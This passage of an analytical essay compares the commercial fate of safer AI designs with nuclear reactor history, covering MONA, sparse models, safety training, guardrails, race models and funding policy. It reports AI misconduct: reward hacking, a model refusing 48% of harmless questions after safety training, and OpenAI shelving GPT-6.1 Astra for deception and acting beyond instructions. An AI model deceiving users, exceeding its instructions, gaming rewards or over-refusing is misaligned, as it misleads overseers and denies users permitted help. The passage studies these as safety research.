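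Outside such experiments, it is harder to tell whether the lost reward came from cheating or from a good idea. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss to avoid harmful plans that people do not understand. Their experiments do not show how large the loss would be on long, realistic tasks.

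MONA also requires more oversight. People or other AI systems would have to judge the steps in advance, because developers cannot base approval on how a plan turns out. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, the nationality trick came back. Nor does MONA prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the answers to the tests.

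Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because the risks were still limited. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the case for using it may now be stronger.

### Models that people can read

A neural network's weights are numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, almost none of the weights are zero and each part is involved in many unrelated computations, which makes the model very hard to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this overlap in transformers, the standard design for language models.

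Researchers trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as many parts of the model as it could without hurting performance on the task. The remaining parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

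The circuit for quotation marks had only 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later one copies that information to where the quotation has to close. When the researchers removed a task's circuit and left the rest of the model alone, performance on that task fell sharply.

Understanding a circuit also helped the researchers predict a failure. One model estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to cause errors. It did, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

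Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. They struggled to keep the models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights in total.

Some of the penalty comes from inefficient training methods, which researchers could improve. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made it more capable and easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of these non-zero weights can be understood individually, far more than in dense models. This is further evidence that sparse models are readable, but it does not lower their cost.

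In Kletz's terms, weight-sparse models are an attempt to simplify. Someone still has to find any dangerous tendencies in a simpler model. The researchers took about a day to work out each of three circuits by hand, and each circuit performed a trivial task. The researchers suggest using sparse models mainly for research, or to study a narrow subject such as deception in a dense model, which would avoid most of the cost of replacing the dense model.

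### Reasoning in words or in activations

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) credits this practice with making models more accurate and easier to interpret. The alternative is latent reasoning, in which the model carries its activations (the numbers it computes internally) from one step to the next without turning them into words.

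Text can hold much less information per step than activations, the internal numbers that a latent reasoner works with instead of written words. A model typically chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of around 100,000, so one token can carry about 17 bits. A set of 4,000 activations with 16 bits each can hold up to 64,000 bits. The real advantage would be far smaller than this ratio, because much of that capacity goes unused and an ordinary model can also consult the activations it computed for earlier tokens. Still, a latent reasoner might need fewer steps for the same problem, so a developer who insists on written reasoning may need more computing power or lose some performance, though it is unclear how much.

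In return, the developer gets a record that people and monitoring software can read. But written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what a model does.

### Safety training

For ordinary models, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not drop.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a large loss of capability. They took a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of refusals was short and always used the same reasoning. The other explained at length why the model should refuse. They then tested the model on mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

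| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. This took only ten minutes on eight processors, so nearly all of the sacrifice was in accuracy. The reasoned refusals reduced accuracy much less but prevented far fewer harmful answers. Giving up accuracy does not guarantee a safer model. On another model, the reasoned refusals lowered accuracy on a science test by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

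Work since Huang and colleagues' study suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. They used a simple method, with safety training as a separate last stage, and suspected that refusals written in a style close to the model's own do less damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) pursues a similar idea. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns against assuming that the loss is unavoidable, since results depend on how researchers train and test the model.

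Sun and colleagues trained models on safety and reasoning together and corrected conflicts between the two at each step. For example, if the best change for safety would lower one weight and raise another, but reasoning would improve if the first weight rose, their method cancels the decrease and keeps the increase. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average score for mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8.

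By the usual measure, general test scores, the loss of capability almost disappeared. But the model also refused 48% of harmless questions that merely looked suspicious, compared with 5% before safety training. Extra training on harmless questions reduced this to 22% but lowered safety by a few points. The unchanged general scores appear to come from the version that refused 48%, because its safety results match. Users would notice these refusals, but a mathematics test does not detect them.

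Safety training can also start earlier, with the text from which a model first learns. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one of them, they added invented articles, papers and stories in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the text.

The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in situations where misbehaviour would be tempting, for instance because it would avoid a shutdown. The extra documents cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. In situations that the documents did not cover, the share fell from 40% to 6%. A large difference remained after all the models went through the same later training.

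Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Training on the added documents would take about 200 processor-hours in a run of 20,000, not counting the work of generating them. Most of the benefit also appeared when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training, so a developer would not have to start again. Of the methods here, this one provides the most measured safety relative to the capability and computing time it gives up, but choosing the right answer to a short question is weak evidence of how an agent would behave over a long task.

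### Guardrails that predict consequences

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a guardrail that predicts each action's consequences. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four recent models doing digital office work and simulated household tasks. In the strictest setting, the guardrail checked each proposed action and sent risky ones back for revision.

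For digital work, all four models followed the safety rules better, by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Task completion hardly changed for one model and fell by 1 to 8 points for the others. Results were worse for the household tasks, where the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but fell for the other three.

With the guardrail, the average digital task used about 850,000 tokens instead of 135,000, or 6.3 times as many, and the average household task used 3.2 times as many. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the digital task would cost $4.25 instead of $0.67. That is a small sum for an agent that could delete a company's records, but a large one for an agent sorting routine emails.

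The models' predictions were often poor and missed many risky actions, especially when predicting several steps ahead. Some of the safety gains survived even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider. These results matter for Scientist AI because LawZero wants to use its Predictor as a guardrail. A better predictor should miss fewer risks, but Zhao and colleagues found that agents still broke safety rules later in a task after the researchers had verified the predictions for individual actions.

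### How the costs compare

| Design or method | Extra computing power | Lower scores | Delay and labour | Tasks it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Likely, unmeasured | Unmeasured | No finished method for preparing the data | Acting on its own; answers the guardrail withholds |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Experts must write models and specifications | Anything without a reliable formal model |
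| MONA | Unmeasured | Lower recorded reward, though better programs in one test | Overseers must judge steps in advance | Good plans that overseers cannot recognise |
| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times | None at equal capability, after paying for the computing | Slow manual analysis | Probably anything that needs a frontier model |
| Safety training | Minutes in Huang's test | 0.7 to 31 points in the tests above | Little | Some harmless requests |
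| Alignment pretraining | About 1% in training | Up to 4 points | Generating the documents | None reported |
| Predictive guardrails | 3.2 to 6.3 times the tokens | Up to 8 points of task completion in digital work | Extra checks before each action | Actions the guardrail blocks |

The penalties in computing power are much larger than the penalty for a gas-cooled nuclear plant, which EPRI expected to cost 33% more to build than a conventional one. If a task takes $1 of computing on an ordinary model, it would take $3 to $6 with a predictive guardrail and $100 to $1,000 on a weight-sparse model of equal ability. Cheaper chips would lower all three costs but not change the ratios between them.

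How much a missing ability matters depends on the customer. A laboratory that wants to know which of its experiments is most likely to succeed loses little if the Predictor cannot act. A company that wants an agent to run its accounts would also need the surrounding code, and the safety argument does not cover the Predictor and that code together.

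## Does the reactor history predict the fate of safer AI designs?

The reactor history gives good reason to expect that AI developers will not pay much for safety that mostly protects other people. It is a weaker guide to methods that cost little or improve the product, because developers can test these on small models and add them to systems they already sell. OpenAI and Microsoft both announced prominent safety decisions in September 2026, but neither committed to a new kind of AI.

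### How researchers have used the comparison

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, liken today's language models to early nuclear reactors. In their account, the first designers concentrated on getting energy from fission, and engineers then added safety devices to control the designs' weaknesses. Engineers learned from Chernobyl and similar disasters that added devices were not enough, which led to a great deal of research on reactors that were safe by design. They want AI developers to learn the same lesson without first having a disaster.

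They propose having an existing model rewrite the training text so that a new model absorbs values and facts together from the start. The new model would be trained on a first-person account of somebody reading *Moby Dick* instead of the bare text, and on a kind grandfather's explanation of how to look after a forest instead of an encyclopedia entry on forestry. The proposal includes no experiments, but later tests of alignment pretraining by Tice and colleagues support the general idea.

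The historical account oversimplifies the timeline a little. Research on safer reactors was under way before the Chernobyl explosion. Engineers in Sweden began work on PIUS in 1979, and EBR-II passed its tests three weeks before the explosion. The account also leaves out what happened after the research, which is relevant here because almost nobody bought the safer designs it produced.

Aydin and colleagues foresee that customers may prefer a neutral model that they can adapt to any product, because a model with built-in values may not change roles as easily. They reply that a product has little competitive advantage if anyone can subvert it with a cunning prompt. That argument should persuade a bank that runs a public chatbot, but not a customer who wants to change the model's values.

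Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with the early years of nuclear technology, international rivalry, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Competition between reactor designs is not one of these topics. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can serve as a warning against failed policies or make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

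The reactor history can predict the fate of safer AI designs only where the causes are alike, so the causes have to be compared one by one. If utilities rejected safer reactors because a first plant cost billions, and an AI developer faces no such cost, the history predicts nothing on that point. Hatz also cites other scholars' warning that nuclear history is a single case, and nobody can see how it would have gone under other conditions.

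### When everyone shares the harm

The Price-Anderson Act limited what an American utility had to pay after an accident. A utility with a safer reactor still had to help pay for the damage if another utility's reactor melted down. AI developers may face an extreme version of this problem.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. The winner takes nearly everything, but a catastrophe hurts both players equally, whoever causes it. Tan finds that under these assumptions, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy.

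An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the first company to deploy earns 100 if its system works, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each company 2,000. A company that deploys first can expect to earn 90 and lose 200, for a total of −110. If it lets its rival go first, it earns nothing and can still expect to lose 200, so deploying is better by 90. If the catastrophe costs 20,000 instead, the totals are −1,910 and −2,000, and deploying is still better by 90. Yet both companies would do better if neither deployed, since each would then be at zero.

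Tan finds that the "suicide region", the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss, grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters would not stop the race either, because the prize for winning would remain. The nuclear record supports a less bleak forecast, since regulators imposed changes after Three Mile Island even on plants still under construction.

The result depends on two strong assumptions: that the rival will deploy anyway, and that second place is worth almost nothing. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and can settle on restraint if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first. Several companies now sell competing AI models, so second place is clearly worth something. Tan's model may describe a final sprint to AGI, but it fits the ordinary market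 for AI products less well.

### Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat safety as something a firm can buy in varying amounts. Each firm buys computing power at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Two formulas give the results:

- performance = B × (computing for performance)^β
- safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

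A and B measure how productive the firm is at each task, while α and β measure how quickly extra computing helps. The most important variable is θ, which sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is high, the safety tax is large, and if it is negative, better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be negative where the market accepts only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

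Safety is expressed as odds, so a value of 4 means that a firm has a four-to-one chance, or 80%, of not causing a disaster. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the firms' performance added together. Its expected payoff is:

(chance of no disaster × chance of winning × prize) − (chance of disaster × the firm's own loss) − cost of computing

In the main version, any firm can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. In an example with invented numbers, two firms compete for a $100 billion prize, and a disaster would cost each of them $20 billion. Each firm spends $10 billion on five units of computing. A careful firm puts four units into safety and one into performance, which gives it safety odds of 4. A hasty firm does the reverse. With α and β at 0.5, haste doubles a firm's performance and halves its safety odds, even if θ is zero.

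| Choices | Chance of disaster | First firm's expected payoff | Second firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 36% | $14.8 billion | $14.8 billion |
| First hasty, second careful | 47% | $16.2 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Both hasty | 56% | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

If the second firm is careful, the first gains by being hasty, and the second then does better by copying it. Both end up worse off than if they had stayed careful, and the table leaves out the harm a disaster would do to the rest of the world.

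Jensen and colleagues used a computer to search for equilibria, combinations of choices where no firm gains by changing only its own. One result is that cheaper computing makes identical firms safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when it is above. Suppose two identical firms each quadruple their computing for both safety and performance, again with α and β at 0.5. Their performance doubles. The extra safety computing doubles their safety odds, but the higher performance divides those odds by 2^θ. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by about 40%. If θ is 2, they fall by half.

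Reactors offer examples of both high and low θ. A gas-cooled core becomes harder to cool passively as it gets larger, so its θ is high. Westinghouse nearly doubled the output of the AP600 and still estimated a lower core damage frequency, which suggests a low θ. Nobody knows the value for AI. Researchers have mostly measured safety taxes by comparing models of one size before and after safety training, which does not show how the tax changes as models become more capable.

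In the model, a large enough computing subsidy to one firm makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm can be careful without losing its lead. A modest subsidy can increase the danger, since a rival may cut safety to keep up. Even subsidising the more safety-conscious firm can increase the danger. Helping that firm reliably reduces the danger only if the rival believes safety is far easier than it is and only the winner can cause a disaster.

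Jensen and colleagues checked these results at many combinations of parameter values but did not prove that they hold for all of them. In the model, firms choose once, cannot leave the race, and compete for a prize of fixed size. The model's formula for safety rests on much less evidence than its formula for performance.

The model also leaves a gap in the comparison with reactors, because its firms choose how much to spend on safety but not which design to build, and a design does not improve as others adopt it. The model can therefore explain why a careful firm loses to a hasty one, but not why a late design loses to an early one, which Arthur's model of competing technologies does explain.

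### More competitors and more speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. As more firms enter the model, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is similar to Tan's: a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always speed up development, but below the critical level they can also reduce the risk, because each firm can put more into safety.

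A firm can sometimes make the race safer by committing to go slower. If its rivals believe it, they should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. This is consistent with Jensen and colleagues' finding that helping a careful firm can make its rival more reckless, because a subsidy makes the careful firm a stronger competitor, while a commitment to go slower makes it a less threatening one.

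Both models assume a large reward for winning, and neither includes data on what AI companies spend on safety. But the competitive pressure they describe was weaker in the nuclear industry. American utilities in the 1960s and 1970s were mostly regulated monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers without risk of losing them to a utility with a cheaper reactor, and they still did not pay for safer designs. AI companies do risk losing customers to cheaper competitors, so in this respect the reactor history may understate how hard it is for safer designs to succeed.

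### Lock-in among AI designs

Aydin and colleagues write that developers train models for capability first and align them later because of how the field happened to develop, not because research showed this order was best. Early models were so limited that developers naturally focused on making them more capable. By the time alignment seemed urgent, they had established training methods and looked for ways to add alignment to them. Cowan gives a similar account of light-water reactors, which gained their head start before anyone had properly compared the alternatives.

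The usual AI design now has the kind of advantages light-water reactors had by 1970. Engineers know how to train it, software libraries support it, and chip makers design their products around the calculations it needs. How much these advantages matter depends on how far a safer design departs from the usual one.

Safety training, alignment pretraining and MONA all keep the ordinary model, so they can use the same chips and most of the same software. Weight-sparse models are less suited to those chips, which are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once and save little time when most of the numbers are zeros scattered at random. Part of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold penalty may therefore come from the hardware. Chip makers could design for sparse models, but they have little reason to until somebody wants to run them on a large scale.

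Scientist AI could probably run on existing chips, but its developers would have to rewrite the training data, and customers who have built their businesses around agents would have to reorganise their work. Guaranteed safe AI needs people who can write formal models and specifications, which few software engineers are trained to do.

Unfamiliarity counted heavily against PIUS in 1992, even though its promised cost was close to the AP-600's. By analogy, the AI designs that depart furthest from current practice would have the most trouble finding buyers, even if their other disadvantages were modest.

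### Models that last months and reactors that last decades

Vogtle's first new reactor took more than nine years to build, and a utility expects to run a reactor for decades. AI companies replace their products much faster. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models later that month and planned another for October. An AI developer that chooses the wrong design can therefore correct the mistake long before a utility could.

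Fast replacement weakens the comparison less than it might seem to. Buyers in Arthur's model also make a new choice each time, and the market still locks in because the leading design has improved more by the time they choose. Fast replacement gives a safer design more chances to enter the market, but the usual design also gets more rounds of improvement.

Suppose the cost of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year for every design. A safer design that needs 100 times as much computing as an ordinary model would then take two years to match today's ordinary model at today's price. At that point, a hospital satisfied with today's ability could switch without paying more than it does now. That wouldn't work for a software company that needs the best agent available, because ordinary models would also have improved over those two years.

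A more important difference is that safer AI training methods are much cheaper to test. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 processor-hours for a training run, which would cost about $60,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Eligible spending on X-energy's first plant and its related fuel factory could reach $4.2 billion, about 70,000 times as much. Many laboratories can afford to try a safer training method, and once one publishes a good result, others can copy it without building anything comparable to a first plant.

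But a result on a small model may not hold for a large one, and a full-scale trial uses computing power that could have gone toward a product to sell. The developer who pays for the trial also cannot stop rivals from copying a published method, so developers may still run too few trials, as Cowan argued about utilities.

Cheap tests of a safer AI method measure its effect on performance better than they measure how much danger it removes. Chinese engineers could switch off a reactor's power and watch its temperature. An AI developer can run far more tests than that, but can still miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, or only when a model has enough access to do serious harm.

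### The "clean energy" argument

*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an essay from the company AE Studio published soon after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, argues that safety need not be a burden. For decades people dismissed renewable energy as an expensive luxury. Then research, public support and large-scale production cut the price of solar panels from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. The essay predicts that alignment will follow the same path, from a burden developers accept reluctantly to something they need to compete.

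Its best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models less harmful, but leading companies adopted it largely because it made models much better at conversation and following instructions. Anthropic reported in 2022 that this kind of training made its large models more capable.

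RLHF is an exception to the reactor pattern, much like the air brake, which helped railways run more productively while protecting their workers. A customer who asks an agent to tidy a folder does not want it to delete the folder, so the obedience that RLHF trains is part of what the customer pays for. Passive cooling gave reactor buyers no such everyday benefit because it matters mainly in an accident.

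RLHF rewards what people notice and like. A model can please its users and still deceive them, and Bengio's group designed Scientist AI partly out of concern that rewarding approval encourages deception. Commercial demand is therefore good at producing visible obedience, but it does less to encourage protection against rare disasters or harm to people who are not customers.

The essay also lists ten papers in which alignment techniques improved performance, but some of these techniques count as alignment only in a loose sense. One lets a model generate, combine and refine its own answers to planning problems, and another improves a model's mathematics by giving feedback at each step. Both make a model more accurate, but not necessarily less likely to deceive. A commenter raised a related worry about subsidies, that companies could present ordinary capability work as safety research and officials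 might not be able to tell the difference.

Other commenters objected that the argument assumes solutions to deception and to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people or training processes aim for it. One thought it also assumed that nobody would build a dangerously capable system before alignment had improved enough. The essay concedes that the methods it lists are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

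A large cost penalty can disappear, as it did for solar power. The price per watt fell by a factor of more than 300, which is within the range of the penalty for weight-sparse models. But that took about half a century, and fossil fuels did not become hundreds of times cheaper in the meantime. Ordinary AI models are improving quickly, so a safer design has to improve even faster to catch up. Solar panels also deliver the same electricity as a coal plant, whereas a non-agentic AI does not deliver the same service as an agent.

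### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Gangwar notes that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without help.

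OpenAI therefore gave up a more capable product, at least temporarily, because of alignment test results. We would not expect this if competition overrode all concern for safety. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company and adds that it had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns.

The economic models allow for such a decision, since in them a firm that would lose money in a disaster spends something on safety even in a race. The cost to OpenAI also seems to have been limited, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep selling it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the new model back, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product. The case is better evidence that a company will delay a flawed model than that it will accept a permanent disadvantage.

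Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI chose a safer architecture. It applied a safety threshold to the usual one, much as a utility might refuse to start any light-water reactor that failed inspection, yet never buy a safer design such as PIUS.

Jackson's main objection is that a private company should not make such decisions alone. No American regulator has to license an AI model before its release the way the NRC licenses a reactor, so a developer with a safer design can start selling it without years of review. That removes an obstacle, though probably not the decisive one, since the AP600 passed its review and still found no buyer. Without a licensing requirement, there is also no regulator to keep less safe competitors off the market.

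### Microsoft's draft code

Two weeks before OpenAI's decision, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that puts human control ahead of capability. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, lists some of the main rules: Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown, it must communicate in ways that people can understand, and any violation of the code counts as a failure, which is meant to discourage a model from finishing a task by dangerous means.

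The Week's *Microsoft pursues digital intelligence ‘aligned to human values’ in shift from OpenAI* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks it will be necessary to give up "some level of capability" so that people stay in control. This is similar to the trade that designers of passively safe reactors offered to utilities, except that Microsoft is proposing it for its own products.

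Microsoft's humanist AI code is so far a statement of intent. It covers only the models that Microsoft develops itself (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*), so it would not bind another company's model running on Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft's own models fell behind, its customers could switch to another company's without leaving Microsoft. Microsoft would then lose less by keeping to the code, but the code would also protect fewer people.

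Most of the rules describe how a model should behave and leave open how engineers should build it, so a developer could try to meet them with ordinary safety training. The rule about understandable communication might also restrict the design. If Microsoft applied it to a model's reasoning as well as its messages, it would rule out latent reasoning, in which the model does not put its intermediate steps into words, and this might reduce the model's performance somewhat.

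Microsoft AI hints at a larger change in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which describes systems that mostly work in a particular domain, with limits on their autonomy. A system built only for medical diagnosis, for example, might be unable to run a cyberattack because it had never learned how. Such systems would be safer in Kletz's sense if the limits came from what they could do, and not from instructions they might disobey. The description is too general to show which kind of limit Microsoft intends.

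### The comparison point by point

The economic pressures on reactors apply to AI more closely than the engineering and licensing obstacles do. Some entries below differ between designs because alignment pretraining and Scientist AI have little in common commercially.

| Point | Reactors | AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost: who pays for harm | The law capped owners' payments after an accident | Developers would bear only part of a catastrophe's cost | Holds |
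| Cost: price of the safer design | Estimates of 13% to 33% more to build | From about 1% more computing in training to 1,000 times as much | Holds for expensive designs, fails for cheap methods |
| Cost: first full-scale trial | Billions of dollars for some designs | Cheap on small models, unmeasured for most designs at full scale | Fails for small trials, unknown for large ones |
| Licensing | Years of review before a plant could operate | No comparable American licence | Fails |
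| Incumbency: tools and skills | Trained staff and suppliers favoured light water | Chips, software and skills favour ordinary models | Holds for designs that depart far from current practice |
| Incumbency: life of the product | Decades | Often months | Fails, though lock-in is still possible |
| Performance: everyday use | Passive cooling did not make the electricity more valuable | Obedience can make a model more useful | Fails for safety that users notice |
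| Performance: abilities given up | Less output per unit, but the same electricity | Some designs cannot act on their own or handle tasks without a formal model | Unknown, since no such system has been on sale |

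## Which policies could bring a safer AI design into use?

For a safer AI design to come into use, somebody has to pay to build it at full scale, and customers have to choose it over ordinary models. Grants can pay for building it. Taxes, liability law, government purchasing and regulation could change what customers choose or what developers may sell. By December 2026, Canada and Germany had committed money to one such design, while the other measures were mostly proposals.

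### Public and philanthropic money

LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, opened in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. This is apparently in Canadian dollars, since The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* gives US$30 million. A Gates Foundation grant later raised the total above US$35 million. In February 2026, the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which hoped to grow to more than 200 staff, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

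LawZero's large funding came in September, when Canada and Germany announced C$300 million. The money is for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero (2026) describes the sum as "up to" C$300 million. Yoshua Bengio puts it at more than $200 million, presumably in US dollars, and mentions a plan to secure billions more (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*).

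The $200 million is about a tenth of the $2.1 billion that the US government has promised X-energy, including the extra $1 billion announced in August 2026. Assuming a leading AI model costs $1 billion to train, $200 million would pay for a fifth of one training run. At $5 billion, it would pay for 4%. The money would also have to cover salaries. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, 200 people would cost $40 million a year and use up the $200 million in five years, leaving nothing for computers. By comparison, investors have valued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American.

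LawZero may not have to match that spending, because its first product, which it plans to demonstrate in 2027, will be a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Customers could buy it without giving up their agents. But the guardrail is an added safeguard, so its success would not show whether customers will accept a non-agentic AI in place of an agent. The guardrail might also encourage developers to release riskier agents, much as reactor designers used better fuel to argue for lighter buildings.

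Grants also don't create customers. South Africa's gas-cooled reactor still had no buyer when its public funding ended. A government can back the wrong design too, although LawZero's approach is not the only one with public support. Britain's ARIA is funding a different one.

### Tax incentives

Developers collect the profits from powerful AI, while other people would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the SMU Law Review, argue that this is why AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They think rules that would force companies to bear the risk are largely unavailable in the United States, because people see such rules as holding back American firms alone. So they propose using the tax code in three ways:

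- A tax credit would pay back part of what developers spend on safety research.
- Customers would get an incentive to buy secure AI products.
- The government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects.

A tax credit for safety research is attractive because it makes that research more profitable without making other research less profitable, so it gives foreign rivals no obvious advantage. It is an academic proposal, and its success would depend on how tax officials define safety research.

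Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on capability and $100 million on safety, and the credit is 20% of safety spending. The government pays $20 million for the research it meant to encourage. If the developer's accountants can relabel a tenth of the capability budget as safety work, the government pays another $100 million for no additional research. The relabeling would be plausible for some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, which can serve both purposes.

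A research credit would also do little for a design that is expensive to run. If a task costs $1 on an ordinary model and $10 on a safer one, the customer needs a $9 subsidy for each task, so the incentive for buyers matters more than the credit for developers. Nonprofits such as LawZero generally pay no income tax, so they would gain from a credit only if they could sell it or receive it in cash.

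### Liability and insurance

Liability law makes the company that causes harm pay for it afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants existing liability to continue alongside any new regulation. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from being sued. He also thinks liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and often criticizes Anthropic, agrees on both points.

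A liability rule based on reasonable care could favour the usual design. If every leading developer sells an ordinary model with safeguards, a court may well decide that this is reasonable care. In many American states, however, a person who sues over a defective design has to show that a feasible safer one existed. Courts have not settled how far such rules cover software, but if they apply to AI, a working Scientist AI could weaken the legal position of other developers. Until someone builds one, they can argue that no practical alternative exists.

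A company also cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion a year on a safer design that removed the risk, even though society as a whole would gain $18 billion a year.

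Compulsory insurance could make developers pay every year for part of a distant risk. A developer with a safer design would then save money immediately if insurers charged it less. A law can easily miss this effect. The Price-Anderson Act, for example, set the same maximum contribution for every reactor regardless of its type. AI insurers would also have to set premiums for disasters that have not happened, on designs that nobody has used. None of the five principles in Amodei's plan for new legislation requires insurance.

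### Government purchasing

A government can also be the first customer. The US Navy's orders for submarine reactors gave light-water reactors their early lead, and a ministry could help a safer AI design in the same way by promising to buy a non-agentic system. The developer would have income to show investors, and later buyers would have a record of how the system performed.

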